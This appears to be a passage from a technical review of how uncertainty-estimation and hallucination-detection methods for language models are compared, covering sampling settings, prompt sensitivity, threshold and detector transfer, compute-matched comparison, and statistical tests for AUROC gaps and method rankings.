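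Token probabilities may also contain more information about reasoning than either study extracted. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked how token uncertainty changed over a response, instead of adding or averaging it, and found that the pattern of change strongly predicted whether the final answer to a mathematical or logical problem was right. A response whose uncertainty falls can have the same average as one whose uncertainty rises, so perplexity would give both the same score.

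## How settings inside a method change its place

Two studies can test "semantic entropy" on the same model and questions and still compute different numbers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) draws five samples, groups them with a small entailment model and gives every group equal weight. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) draws ten samples and weights each group by its probability. The layer used for AttentionScore also varies. Agnimo and colleagues use the model's middle layer, while Bakman and colleagues use the 23rd of 32 because earlier work had found it best for Llama-3-8B.

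### How many samples

Suppose an agreement score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. With five samples it can take only five values, so many answers tie. Here is an invented result for 100 questions:

| Samples that agree | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 60 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 6 | 10 |

The 80 right and 20 wrong answers make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has more agreement in 1,040 of them, and 430 are ties, which count half. AUROC is therefore (1,040 + 215)/1,600 = 0.78. Breaking the ties with a second score that orders three quarters of them correctly would raise AUROC to 0.85. Count-based semantic entropy is only slightly finer than agreement, since there are seven possible combinations of group sizes for five samples.

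Too few samples can also miss some of the meanings a model would produce. With five samples, estimated entropy can't exceed log 5, or 1.61. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), GPT-4o's semantic entropy on 175 programming problems rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly as the number of samples increased.

McCabe and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed:

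estimated meanings = (meanings seen × samples) / (samples − meanings seen only once)

If ten samples contain four meanings, two of them seen once, the estimated total number of meanings is 4 × 10/8 = 5. The method combines this formula with EigV, another estimate of the number of meanings. The correction brought ten-sample entropy closer to the value from 100 samples, and it detected wrong answers better than the other text-only versions of semantic entropy. The estimated number of meanings, used as the uncertainty score, detected them even better.

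The model that groups the samples also matters. If six samples read "1998" and four read "1 October 1998", a model that separates the two answers gives an entropy of 0.67, and one that groups them together gives 0. *SeSE* (2025), which proposes a new sampling method, used GPT-5-mini to group samples for semantic entropy but small entailment models for its own method. Any difference between the two results therefore reflects both the formula and the grouping model.

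### Sampling budgets in reasoning models

Each extra sample from a reasoning model is another long chain of reasoning, so the number of samples largely determines the cost. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured what the extra samples add. They ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks and generated ten samples per question, each with an answer and a stated confidence. They then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten and computed AUROC for three scores:

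- Self-report is the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer.
- Agreement is the share of samples that gave that answer.
- The combination is the average of the other two.

| Tasks | Score | 1 sample | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | Self-report | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combination | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
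| Science and related (8) | Self-report | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combination | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other (6) | Self-report | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combination | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

On the science tasks, adding a second sample and combining self-report with agreement gains 0.064 over a single self-report. The combination then gains about 0.004 from each of the next three samples and less than 0.002 from each of the last three. Self-report alone gains 0.020 from the second sample, 0.007 from each of the next three, and 0.001 from each of the last three. Agreement alone gains 0.022 from each of the third, fourth and fifth samples, and 0.008 from each later one.

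Tie-breaking probably explains much of the early gain from combining agreement with stated confidence. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers share a value, and stated confidence can order them. Del and colleagues found that the weights given to the two scores hardly mattered, which fits this explanation.

The gain in mathematics looks larger, at 0.129, but it falls to 0.079 without AIME, a set of 60 competition problems that makes up a third of the average. With two samples, gpt-oss-20b got only two or three of these problems wrong, so its AUROC on AIME depends on very few answers.

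The three scores keep the same order at every budget in these averages, but the order can change on a single task. With DeepSeek-R1-8B on engineering questions, self-report leads agreement 0.801 to 0.767 with two samples but trails it 0.819 to 0.847 with eight. On law questions, agreement leads from two samples onwards. The averages might cross at higher budgets, since self-report's lead in the humanities shrinks from 0.071 to 0.013.

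Drawing more samples also changes the answers. The most common answer from gpt-oss-20b was right on 78.7% of physics questions with two samples and 84.0% with eight. Some of the change in AUROC may therefore come from a different set of mistakes to detect.

### Temperature, length and the answer being scored

At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1, they become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5. Ten samples then all agree about 19% of the time instead of 3%. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), the paper that introduced EigV, warns that lowering the temperature makes uncertainty harder for sampling methods to estimate.

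Token-probability methods were less sensitive to temperature in *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which tested Phi-3.5-Mini on 500 maths problems at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. The summed negative log-probability was among the best scores at every temperature. Scores averaged over the length of the answer improved as the temperature rose but still ranked below it. Length normalisation therefore affected the ranking more than temperature did. Its effect can be much larger, as it was for Llama-2-13B on questions about things that do not exist.

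Software can also affect the recorded probabilities, even when two papers list the same settings. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's API and vLLM, a popular program for running models, typically return log-probabilities for temperature 1, whatever temperature produced the answer. In the example above, the recorded probability of the first answer could be 0.70 or 0.84, depending on the software.

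*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) argues that agreement methods need distinct, probable alternative answers, and proposes generating them with beam search rather than random sampling. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step.

Studies also differ in which answers they mark right or wrong. Like Farquhar and colleagues, McCabe and colleagues marked a separate low-temperature answer, while *Generating with Confidence* also tested marking each sample individually. Marking each sample can favour methods that score individual answers over those that give one score per question. Suppose a model answers every question correctly with probability 0.7 and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.3. If a study marks random samples, sequence probability has an AUROC of 1.00, while semantic entropy, which is the same for every question, has an AUROC of 0.50. If the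 study marks only the most likely answer to each question, all the marked answers are right, so there are no errors to detect.

The decoding rule can also reverse a ranking. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared sequence probability with mean token entropy on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One of their decoding rules was contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that the model rates much higher than a smaller model does. These are the PRRs, using ROUGE-L to measure quality on TriviaQA and Comet, a learned quality measure, on translation:

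| Task and decoding rule | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, greedy | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| TriviaQA, contrastive | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| German to English, greedy | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| German to English, contrastive | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Contrastive decoding changes both the answers and their probabilities, so the experiment can't show which change caused the reversals.

### Rewording the prompt

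The wording of a confidence prompt can matter more than an extra sample. Del and colleagues compared six ways of asking a model to state its confidence. In mathematics, a plain request had an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.694 for a request to reflect on certainty. In the humanities, the reflective prompt did better, with 0.714 against 0.700. Their main experiments used the reflective prompt, so they may have understated how well stated confidence can perform in mathematics.

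Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether confidence stays the same when the instruction changes but the answer doesn't. They ran ten methods on 11 models with ten instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across prompts that produced equivalent answers. On two of their four datasets, SciQ and PopQA, every method's score averaged between 0.89 and 0.99, so confidence typically moved by 0.01 to 0.11.

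Confidence therefore mostly stayed stable under these mild changes, but the ranking of answers may not have. A method can look robust just because its scores fall in a narrow range. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns sequence likelihood into a calibrated confidence, raised robustness on SciQ from 0.94 to 0.99 while AUROC stayed at 0.68. AttentionScore also had a robustness of 0.99 on SciQ, but its AUROC was only 0.55.

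The study also measured sensitivity, which is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. Most methods had low sensitivity. P(IK), a classifier, scored 0.00 because it predicts success from the question alone. It can still get a good AUROC if questions vary in difficulty. In a simulation, a score based only on each question's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83. The study didn't test sampling methods, so its results don't show how well agreement between samples holds up under rewording.

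Bakman and colleagues compared 19 methods, including sampling methods, on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the prompt harmed AttentionScore but did little or no harm to most other methods, and it sometimes helped token-probability methods. One or two typing errors also did little harm to most methods. Telling the model to be confident lowered PRR more, especially for token-probability methods on GPT-4o-mini. PRR fell less for methods based on agreement.

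The GPT-4o-mini prompt came from an automated search for wording that damaged three particular methods, so the results reflect something closer to a deliberate attack than to ordinary changes in wording. Two of the three targets were agreement methods, which makes the resilience of that family more convincing.

### Moving a threshold to new data

A threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds on 500 labelled questions to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 test questions. They averaged the absolute difference over all targets from 0% to 100%. These are some errors for Llama-3-8B, tested on TriviaQA:

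| Method | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| SAPLMA (trained) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

AttentionScore had the smallest error of the 19 methods when the threshold came from TriviaQA, but the third largest when it came from school maths. Only semantic entropy, Eccentricity (an agreement method) and MARS (a token-probability method that gives more weight to important words) had low errors in every setting. Stated confidence was inaccurate even when the threshold came from the same dataset, probably because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. If half the wrong answers have a confidence of 90 and the other half 95, no threshold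 can catch exactly a quarter of them.

Other measures of threshold transfer can mostly reflect the error rate. *HalluScan* (2026) used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Thresholds from domains with many errors scored 0.82 to 0.85 on similar domains but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where only 2.5% of answers were wrong. Flagging every answer as wrong would have scored 0.05 on the commonsense questions and 0.96 in the science domain, where 93% of answers were wrong.

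Bakman and colleagues also adapted the methods to long text by splitting each answer into claims. Scoring a claim as a reply to the original prompt worked worst. The best approach wrote a new question for each claim, had the model answer it, and scored that new answer if it matched the claim. Averaging over five such questions helped further, but the methods still did worse than on short answers. Rankings on long text therefore depend partly on this procedure, which also requires more computation.

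### Trained detectors on unfamiliar data

Trained detectors often lead when the test resembles their training data. In tests by Bakman and colleagues with Llama-3-8B, the best PRR was 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on GSM8K. The two trained methods, LARS and SAPLMA, were both trained on questions from these two datasets. Without them, the best PRR was 0.68 on TriviaQA and 0.59 on GSM8K.

That lead can disappear on other data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) moved detectors between medical datasets, and *TriLens* (2026) moved three detectors between four benchmarks. These are some of the AUROCs:

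| Detector | Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA, Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Medical detector, BioMistral-7B | PubMedQA (artificial) | 0.95 | 0.50 and 0.47 |
| TriLens | average of four benchmarks | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| ICR Probe | average of four benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | average of four benchmarks | 0.78 | 0.68 |

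An untrained method with an AUROC of 0.60 would beat the first three detectors on the unfamiliar datasets shown. The last three detectors lose less AUROC and stay in the same order.

Dubanowska and colleagues found a likely reason for the collapse from RAGTruth to SQuAD. In RAGTruth, 86% of Llama-2-7B's descriptions of structured data contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of its question answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every description of structured data and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as the published result for SAPLMA. A simple probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the model's internal state. A detector can therefore score well on RAGTruth by recognising the task, which doesn't help on SQuAD.

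Detectors trained on RAGTruth can transfer to other datasets. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), they scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from another benchmark, HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on HaluEval's summaries, even though RAGTruth includes summaries. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a detector trained on TriviaQA was tested on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, and scored 0.85 with Mistral and 0.71 with Qwen. Transfer depends on the pair of datasets and on the model.

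Moving a detector between models can mean applying it to another model's hidden states or using it to check text another model wrote. Deng and colleagues applied detectors trained on one 8-billion-parameter model directly to the hidden states of another, and AUROC fell close to chance. This is unsurprising because two models can store the same information in different directions. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports better results from using detectors trained on one model to check text written by others. This can work if the detector's own model processes the text, because the detector still receives the kind of hidden states it was trained on.

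### Comparing methods at equal cost

A fair comparison has to count what each method needs, both before and during use:

| Method | Extra work per answer | Access to the model | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | almost none | token probabilities | none |
| Stated confidence | a few tokens or a short second prompt | text | none |
| P(True) with sampled ideas | several samples and a second prompt | token probabilities | none |
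| Count-based semantic entropy | several samples and grouping | text | none |
| SAPLMA, as Bakman and colleagues ran it | one small classifier | hidden states | 13,000 questions |

Ou and colleagues classify trained probes as single-pass methods because each score needs only one run of the model. This classification leaves out the work of collecting labels and training the probes.

A complex method's apparent advantage can disappear when methods are compared using equal compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that two methods that have a model criticise and revise its answers were less accurate than plain repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. The paper didn't test uncertainty, but the same principle applies to uncertainty methods, which can be compared by giving each the same amount of compute and using it in the best way for that method. With two samples on the science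 tasks, Del and colleagues' combination scored 0.802, self-report 0.758 and agreement 0.666.

Sampling methods also need different numbers of samples, which a ranking at one sample count can't show. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports competitive results for its method with two extra samples on Qwen2.5-32B, while some rival methods needed up to 16.

A method that ranks slightly lower can be the better choice if it needs much less computing time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) studied models that write by refining a whole text over several steps. The strongest sampling methods ranked above one faster method by PRR, but their scores were only modestly higher (by 2.3% on one model), and they added about a hundred times as much computing time.

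Labelled examples are another resource that can affect a method's rank. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to put 17 untrained methods on a common scale, then averaged their scores. With Llama-3-8B, the average reached a PRR of 0.75 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.68 for the best single untrained method and 0.78 for the best trained one. On GSM8K, it reached 0.60, compared with 0.72 for the best trained method. Labels therefore explain much of the trained methods' lead on TriviaQA but little of it on GSM8K, although running all 17 methods also takes far more computation than running one.

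Comparisons can also mislead if researchers tune a new method but leave its rivals at their default settings. In *Grounding Probes*, compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers seemed necessary for good results with the default regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier fits its training data. After the researchers tuned the regularisation, the full hidden states did slightly better on all but the smallest model. A study that kept the default would have credited compression with an improvement that tuning could provide.

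Settings tuned on one dataset can fail on another even when a method has no trained classifier. ReDeEP, which combines attention with measurements of how much the model draws on its stored knowledge, had an AUROC of 0.62 on the Dolly dataset with settings tuned there. Dubanowska and colleagues found that its AUROC on Dolly fell to 0.50 when the settings were tuned on RAGTruth instead.

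## When a difference in rank is only noise or averaging

An AUROC is measured on a limited set of questions, and another set would give a different figure. If this variation is larger than the gap between two methods, their order is partly luck. Averaging over panels reduces this variation, but different ways of averaging can rank different methods first.

### How uncertain one AUROC is

The usual formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982). For an AUROC of A, with w wrong and r right answers,

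SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (w × r)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the probability that two random wrong answers both score higher than the same right answer. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the probability that one wrong answer scores higher than two random right ones. Both estimates assume a particular shape for the score distributions, so the result is approximate.

In Wang and Zhang's tests, GPT-5-mini got 22 of 500 CoQA questions wrong with the CoT prompt, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68. The formula gives a standard error of 0.064, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.81. The table shows how the standard error changes with the number of answers if the AUROC stays at 0.68.

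| Answers | Wrong | Right | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22 | 478 | 0.064 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 4,978 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 0.032 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 0.024 |
| 2,000 | 1,928 | 72 | 0.028 |

Adding 4,500 right answers barely improves precision. At this AUROC, SE² is roughly 0.088/w + 0.053/r for w wrong and r right answers. For the first row, that is 0.0040 + 0.0001, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 22 wrong answers. Each wrong answer is compared with all 478 right ones, so a single unusual score can move the AUROC by up to 1/22, or 0.045. When most answers are wrong, the small number of right answers limits precision instead. This is why the AUROC in the last row, which has the same counts as one of the panels in the study by Agnimo and colleagues, is less precise than one from 500 evenly split answers.

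### Comparing two methods on the same answers

Two methods that score the same answers share much of their luck. If a wrong answer happens to look very confident, both will probably miss it. The standard error of the gap between them is therefore

SE of gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × c × SE₁ × SE₂)

where c is the correlation between the two estimates. Suppose both standard errors are 0.064. With no correlation, the gap has a standard error of 0.091, and a lead of 0.10 could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.040, and the same lead is 2.5 standard errors from zero.

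The DeLong test, from 1988, estimates the correlation from the answers themselves. For each wrong answer, it finds the share of right answers that it outscores under each method, and takes the difference between the methods. For each right answer, it does the same with the share of wrong answers that outscore it. Then

SE² of gap = (variance of the differences over wrong answers)/w + (variance over right answers)/r

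In the six-answer example that introduced AUROC, P(True) led semantic entropy by 0.89 to 0.78. The per-answer differences between the two methods are 0.67, −0.33 and 0 for the three wrong answers and 0.33, 0 and 0 for the three right ones. The standard error of the lead is √(0.259/3 + 0.037/3) = 0.31, nearly three times the lead itself, which is 0.11.

A bootstrap does the same job by repeated resampling. It randomly draws as many questions as the original set has, with replacement, then recalculates both AUROCs on that sample and records the difference between them. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the differences forms a confidence interval. Agnimo and colleagues compare pairs of methods this way.

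A bootstrap over questions also works when each method produces its own answers, as the CoT and VPD prompts did. VPD's AUROC was 0.12 higher than CoT's, but that is only 1.5 standard errors if we ignore that both prompts were tested on the same questions.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions each, using models up to GPT-5.4. Each method had its own bootstrap interval, and on every dataset the leader's interval overlapped at least one other method's. Overlap is weak evidence of a tie, because a paired test can still separate the two methods. But some of the leads are too small for even a paired test to show a clear difference. On a set of finance and law questions, a classifier called Stacked Hybrid scored 0.746 and TopK, which needs no training labels, scored 0.735. Each interval was about 0.15 wide.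 Even if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the lead would be less than one standard error of the difference.

The study's smallest dataset has 30 long questions about regulatory filings. GPT-5.1's AUROCs on it are all multiples of 1/125, which implies that it got either five answers right and 25 wrong, or the reverse. The best score, 0.784, therefore has a standard error of 0.10 to 0.13, depending on which split is the true one.

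Which method ranked first on this dataset also depended on how the AUROC was calculated. With GPT-4.1-mini, Pawar and colleagues split the 30 questions into five folds, trained the classifiers on four and tested them on the fifth. When they averaged the AUROCs of the five folds, the Gated Hybrid method came first with 0.731. When they pooled the predictions and calculated one AUROC, a version of CoCoA came first with 0.728, and Gated Hybrid fell to 0.688. Averaging compares answers only within a fold of about six, while pooling also compares scores across folds, which come from classifiers trained on different data.

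The bootstrap becomes unreliable on sets this small. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, based on simulations of average scores. AUROC has the same weakness. If all five wrong answers in a test have higher uncertainty scores than every right one, every resample that contains both right and wrong answers gives an AUROC of 1.00, so the interval has zero width.

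### New questions and new answers

A repeat of an experiment could use new questions, or it could use the same questions and let the model answer them again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of noise:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

Rerunning the same questions with several random seeds measures only the variation due to the seeds. Error bars from these reruns can be short even when a different set of 30 questions would have changed which method ranked first. A bootstrap over questions, with one answer to each, captures the variation due to both the seeds and the choice of questions.

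Wang studied accuracy, where better-designed comparisons can detect much smaller differences. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. The threshold falls to 8 points with a paired test, and to 2 to 4 points if the paired test also averages many answers per problem. Across many benchmarks, variation among a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise to paired comparisons than variation among the questions did.

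A rerun by Pawar and colleagues suggests that regenerating a model's answers can change the scores of uncertainty methods too. On 171 financial summaries, TopK had an AUROC of 0.62 with GPT-4.1-mini and ranked first of 13 methods. When they regenerated the model's answers, TopK scored 0.31 and ranked eleventh. On HotpotQA, its AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. The rerun used a text-only configuration and needed new labels, so the new answers may not explain the whole change.

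### Ranking many methods over panels

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, set out the standard procedure for comparing several methods on several datasets. It ranks the methods within each panel, with 1 for the best, and averages the ranks. The Friedman test then asks whether the mean ranks differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. With k methods, N panels and mean ranks R, the statistic is

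χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If the test finds a difference, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The value of q depends on the number of methods and allows for the many pairs being compared. For 10 methods at the 5% level, q is 3.164. With 12 panels, the critical difference is 3.164 × √(110/72) = 3.9 places, so a method with a mean rank of 3 is not clearly better than one with a mean rank of 6.5. Reducing the critical difference to one place would take about 184 panels. With 46 methods and 12 panels, the critical difference is about 22 places, nearly half the table.

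The two tests can disagree. In Demšar's example, four versions of a decision-tree program had mean ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14 over 14 datasets. The Friedman test detected a difference among the versions, but the largest gap between two mean ranks was 1.18, below the critical difference of 1.25, so the data did not show which versions differed.

These calculations assume that panels are independent, but panels that share a dataset or a model are not. The 12 panels in Agnimo et al. cross four datasets with three models, so they provide fewer than 12 independent results. If the three models always produced the same ranking on a given dataset, there would be only four independent results, and the critical difference for 10 methods would be about 6.8 places, when the largest possible gap is nine. The true critical difference is between 3.9 and 6.8, depending on how similar the models'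 rankings are.

### Three winners from one table

Researchers also have to choose what to average. In this invented example, four methods have the following AUROCs on five panels:

| Method | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Panel 5 | Mean AUROC | Mean rank | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.88 | **0.75** | 2.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | **2.0** | 0 |
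| C | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 2.2 | **3** |
| D | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 3.6 | 0 |

Method A has the best mean AUROC because it scores extremely well on two panels. Method B has the best mean rank, although it never ranks first. Method C ranks first most often but is close to chance on the last two panels. Someone who will use one method on many unknown tasks might reasonably prefer B, while someone whose task resembles panel 4 should choose A.

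Removing method D, which is the weakest on average and never wins, changes which method has the best mean rank. C's two fourth places become third places, which improves its mean rank from 2.2 to 1.8. B stays at 2.0, so C takes the lead even though neither method's results have changed.

*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that the other methods in a comparison can also produce a significant difference between two methods that perform equally well. Suppose a new method and an established one each win ten of 20 panels, and the researchers also enter three weaker variants of the new method. When the new method wins, its variants take second to fourth place and the established method comes fifth. When the established method wins, the new one comes second. Their mean ranks are 1.5 and 3.0, a gap larger than the critical difference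 of 1.4, so the new method counts as significantly better. Comparisons of uncertainty methods often include several variants of one method. For example, the 13 methods that Pawar and colleagues tested include three versions of Stacked, two of Gated and two of CoCoA.

The same problem appears in real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared the same two classifiers on 54 datasets several times, each time with two other classifiers added to the pool. The difference between the original two was significant for seven of the ten possible pairs of added classifiers.

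They recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, with a correction for the number of pairs tested. The sign test counts wins, and with 12 independent panels a method needs at least ten to reach the 5% level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the gaps, ranking them from smallest to largest regardless of direction and then adding up the ranks of the gaps favouring each method. For B and C above, the total is 9 to 6 in favour of B, whether or not D is included. Five panels are too few for either test to reach the 5% level.

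Some researchers count only the wins that are significant within a panel. Demšar argues persuasively against this. If one method beat another on 1,000 independent datasets, but never by a significant margin, it would get no wins, even though such a consistent result is very unlikely to be luck.

### Elo ratings

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose summarising a comparison with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rate players. Each game picks a panel and two methods at random, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. All the methods start at 1,000 points, and the expected result for the first method is

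expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of second − rating of first)/400))

After each game, the first method's rating changes by 2 × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second method's rating changes by the opposite amount. When two equally rated methods play, the winner gains one point. Ielanskyi and colleagues repeat this for 100,000 games and average the last 1,000 ratings.

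A 400-point gap in Elo ratings means the higher-rated method has odds of about ten to one of beating the other. Unlike mean ranks, Elo can also use shared opponents to compare methods tested on different panels.

When every method has a result on every panel, Elo orders the methods the same way as mean rank, apart from small random fluctuations. The ratings settle where each method's expected number of wins matches its actual number, so a method with more pairwise wins gets a higher rating. Mean rank depends on the same count, because a method's mean rank equals the total number of methods minus the average number it beats per panel.

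Elo ratings therefore also depend on which weak methods are included. For the invented table, B settles at about 1,108 points, A and C at 1,068 each, and D at 756. Without D, C leads with 1,047, followed by B with 1,000 and A with 953.

The odds implied by the ratings can also mislead. B's 40-point lead over C implies that B should win on 56% of panels, but it wins on only 40%. A single rating per method can't show how the winner depends on the task. This dependence also weakens the case for comparing methods through shared opponents, which assumes that a method is about as strong on one task as on another.

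Elo also ignores the size of a win, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.30. Playing more games doesn't make the result more certain. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 26 panels with correctness labels, which allow 2,366 different games between 14 methods. A run of 100,000 games would repeat each one about 42 times. The variation in the last 1,000 ratings measures how much the algorithm fluctuates, not how much the ratings would change with new panels. The choice of panels matters because nine of the 26 come from the writing tasks in COLLIE and only two from TriviaQA.

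Wang adds that no single error bar per method can be right for every comparison. Similar methods make similar mistakes, so the gap between them has much less noise than the gap between two very different methods.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A ranking can instead give each method a range of possible places. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds these ranges from paired tests. A method's best possible place is one more than the number of rivals that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of methods minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of ten methods are significantly better than a given method and three are significantly worse, its range is third to seventh.

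Testing many pairs produces some false positives, so the tests use Holm's correction. With nine comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below a ninth of the usual threshold, the next below an eighth, and so on until one fails.

The test case was the accuracy of 15 language models on 57 exam subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when all 570,000 results per model were treated as separate observations. But when each subject was treated as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. Both analyses gave the same scores and average gaps, but only the second allows for how the models might compare on a new subject.

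Comparisons of uncertainty methods also require choosing whether to treat answers or datasets as the unit of analysis. Thousands of answers can establish that one method beats another on TriviaQA, but a claim about question answering in general needs datasets as the unit, and most studies have only a handful.

Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest an indifference margin, a gap too small to matter in practice. When they required models to differ by more than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped even when they counted every observation separately.

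### Separating chance from interaction

Two methods can swap places because of noise or because each is better suited to a different task. Statisticians call the second case an interaction between method and panel. The gap between two methods on any panel has three parts:

gap = average gap + interaction + noise

The standard errors show how much the gaps should vary through noise alone. If they vary much more than that, the rest is interaction. A common test is

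Q = Σ (gap − average gap)² / (SE of gap)²

With noise alone, Q should be close to the number of panels minus one.

We can apply the test to two of the swaps that Agnimo and colleagues found. With Llama-2-13B, LUQ's gaps over AttentionScore on three tasks were 0.15, 0.21 and −0.47, each with a standard error of at most about 0.03 if the two scores are uncorrelated. This gives a Q of at least 350, whereas noise alone would produce a Q above 6 only 5% of the time. For the near-tie between mean token entropy and perplexity with Mistral, Q is 0.25, far below the 5% threshold of 3.8, so there is no evidence that the task contributed to the swap.

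Near-ties can also produce a very low Kendall's tau without any interaction. Suppose the true gap between every pair of methods is 0.01 on all panels, and each measured gap has a standard error of 0.02. The measured order of a pair is then wrong 31% of the time on each panel and differs between two panels 43% of the time, so tau averages 0.15. With true gaps of 0.05 and the same standard error, tau would average 0.98.

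A simple check is to split one panel's questions in half at random, rank the methods on each half and calculate tau between the two rankings. Any disagreement must be noise, because the task and the model are the same. If tau is 0.8 between the halves but 0.1 between two tasks, the tasks really do favour different methods. Half a panel gives a noisier ranking than a whole one, so the check tends to overestimate the noise in full-panel rankings.

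Agnimo and colleagues didn't report such a split, but their comparisons between models serve a similar purpose. The rankings of methods agreed well across models on the two Wikipedia tasks, which would be very unlikely if noise had largely determined them. They agreed much less on the other two tasks, so chance could have contributed more to the low agreement between those tasks and others.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found much steadier rankings when it compared 27 methods on models that operate a computer through its screen. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings of two panels was 0.705, which corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.5. Agreement was strongest between datasets with the model held fixed, whereas Agnimo and colleagues found almost no agreement in that comparison. The datasets in the computer-use study all test whether a model can find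 the right place on a screen, so they resemble one another far more than summaries and trivia questions do.

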